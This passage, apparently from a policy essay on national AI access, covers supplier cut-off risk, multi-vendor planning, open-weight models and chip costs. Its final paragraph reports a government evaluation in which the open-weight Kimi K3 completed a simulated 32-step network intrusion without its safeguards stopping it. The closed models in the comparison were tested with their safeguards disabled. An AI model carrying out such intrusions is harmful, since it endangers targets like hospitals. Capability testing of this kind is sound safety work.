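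Access rules would have helped most in the cases of 2025 and 2026. Windsurf needed more notice, and Anthropic's foreign customers needed published criteria for when the government might cut them off. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that governments negotiate such guarantees in advance, as they do for energy supplies. It also advises important organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to practise switching to an open-weight model. Practising the switch may be more useful than a guarantee, because a government might break its guarantee in a crisis.

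Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to speed up one another's data centre projects and to share safety research and accident reports. This could spread AI compute across more countries, but if American companies own the new sites, ownership will stay as concentrated as it is now.

Open weights offer the best protection against a refusal, but a downloaded copy is useful only with enough chips to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight model it announced in July 2026. At about $60,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $4 million, which a government department could afford but few households could.

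Publishing a model also makes dangerous uses harder to stop. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network to break into, a task with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The best closed models succeeded six or seven times out of ten, but the testers had switched off those models' system-level safeguards. If Moonshot learned that criminals were using Kimi K3 to attack hospitals, it could close their accounts on its own service, but they could keep using any copies they had downloaded.
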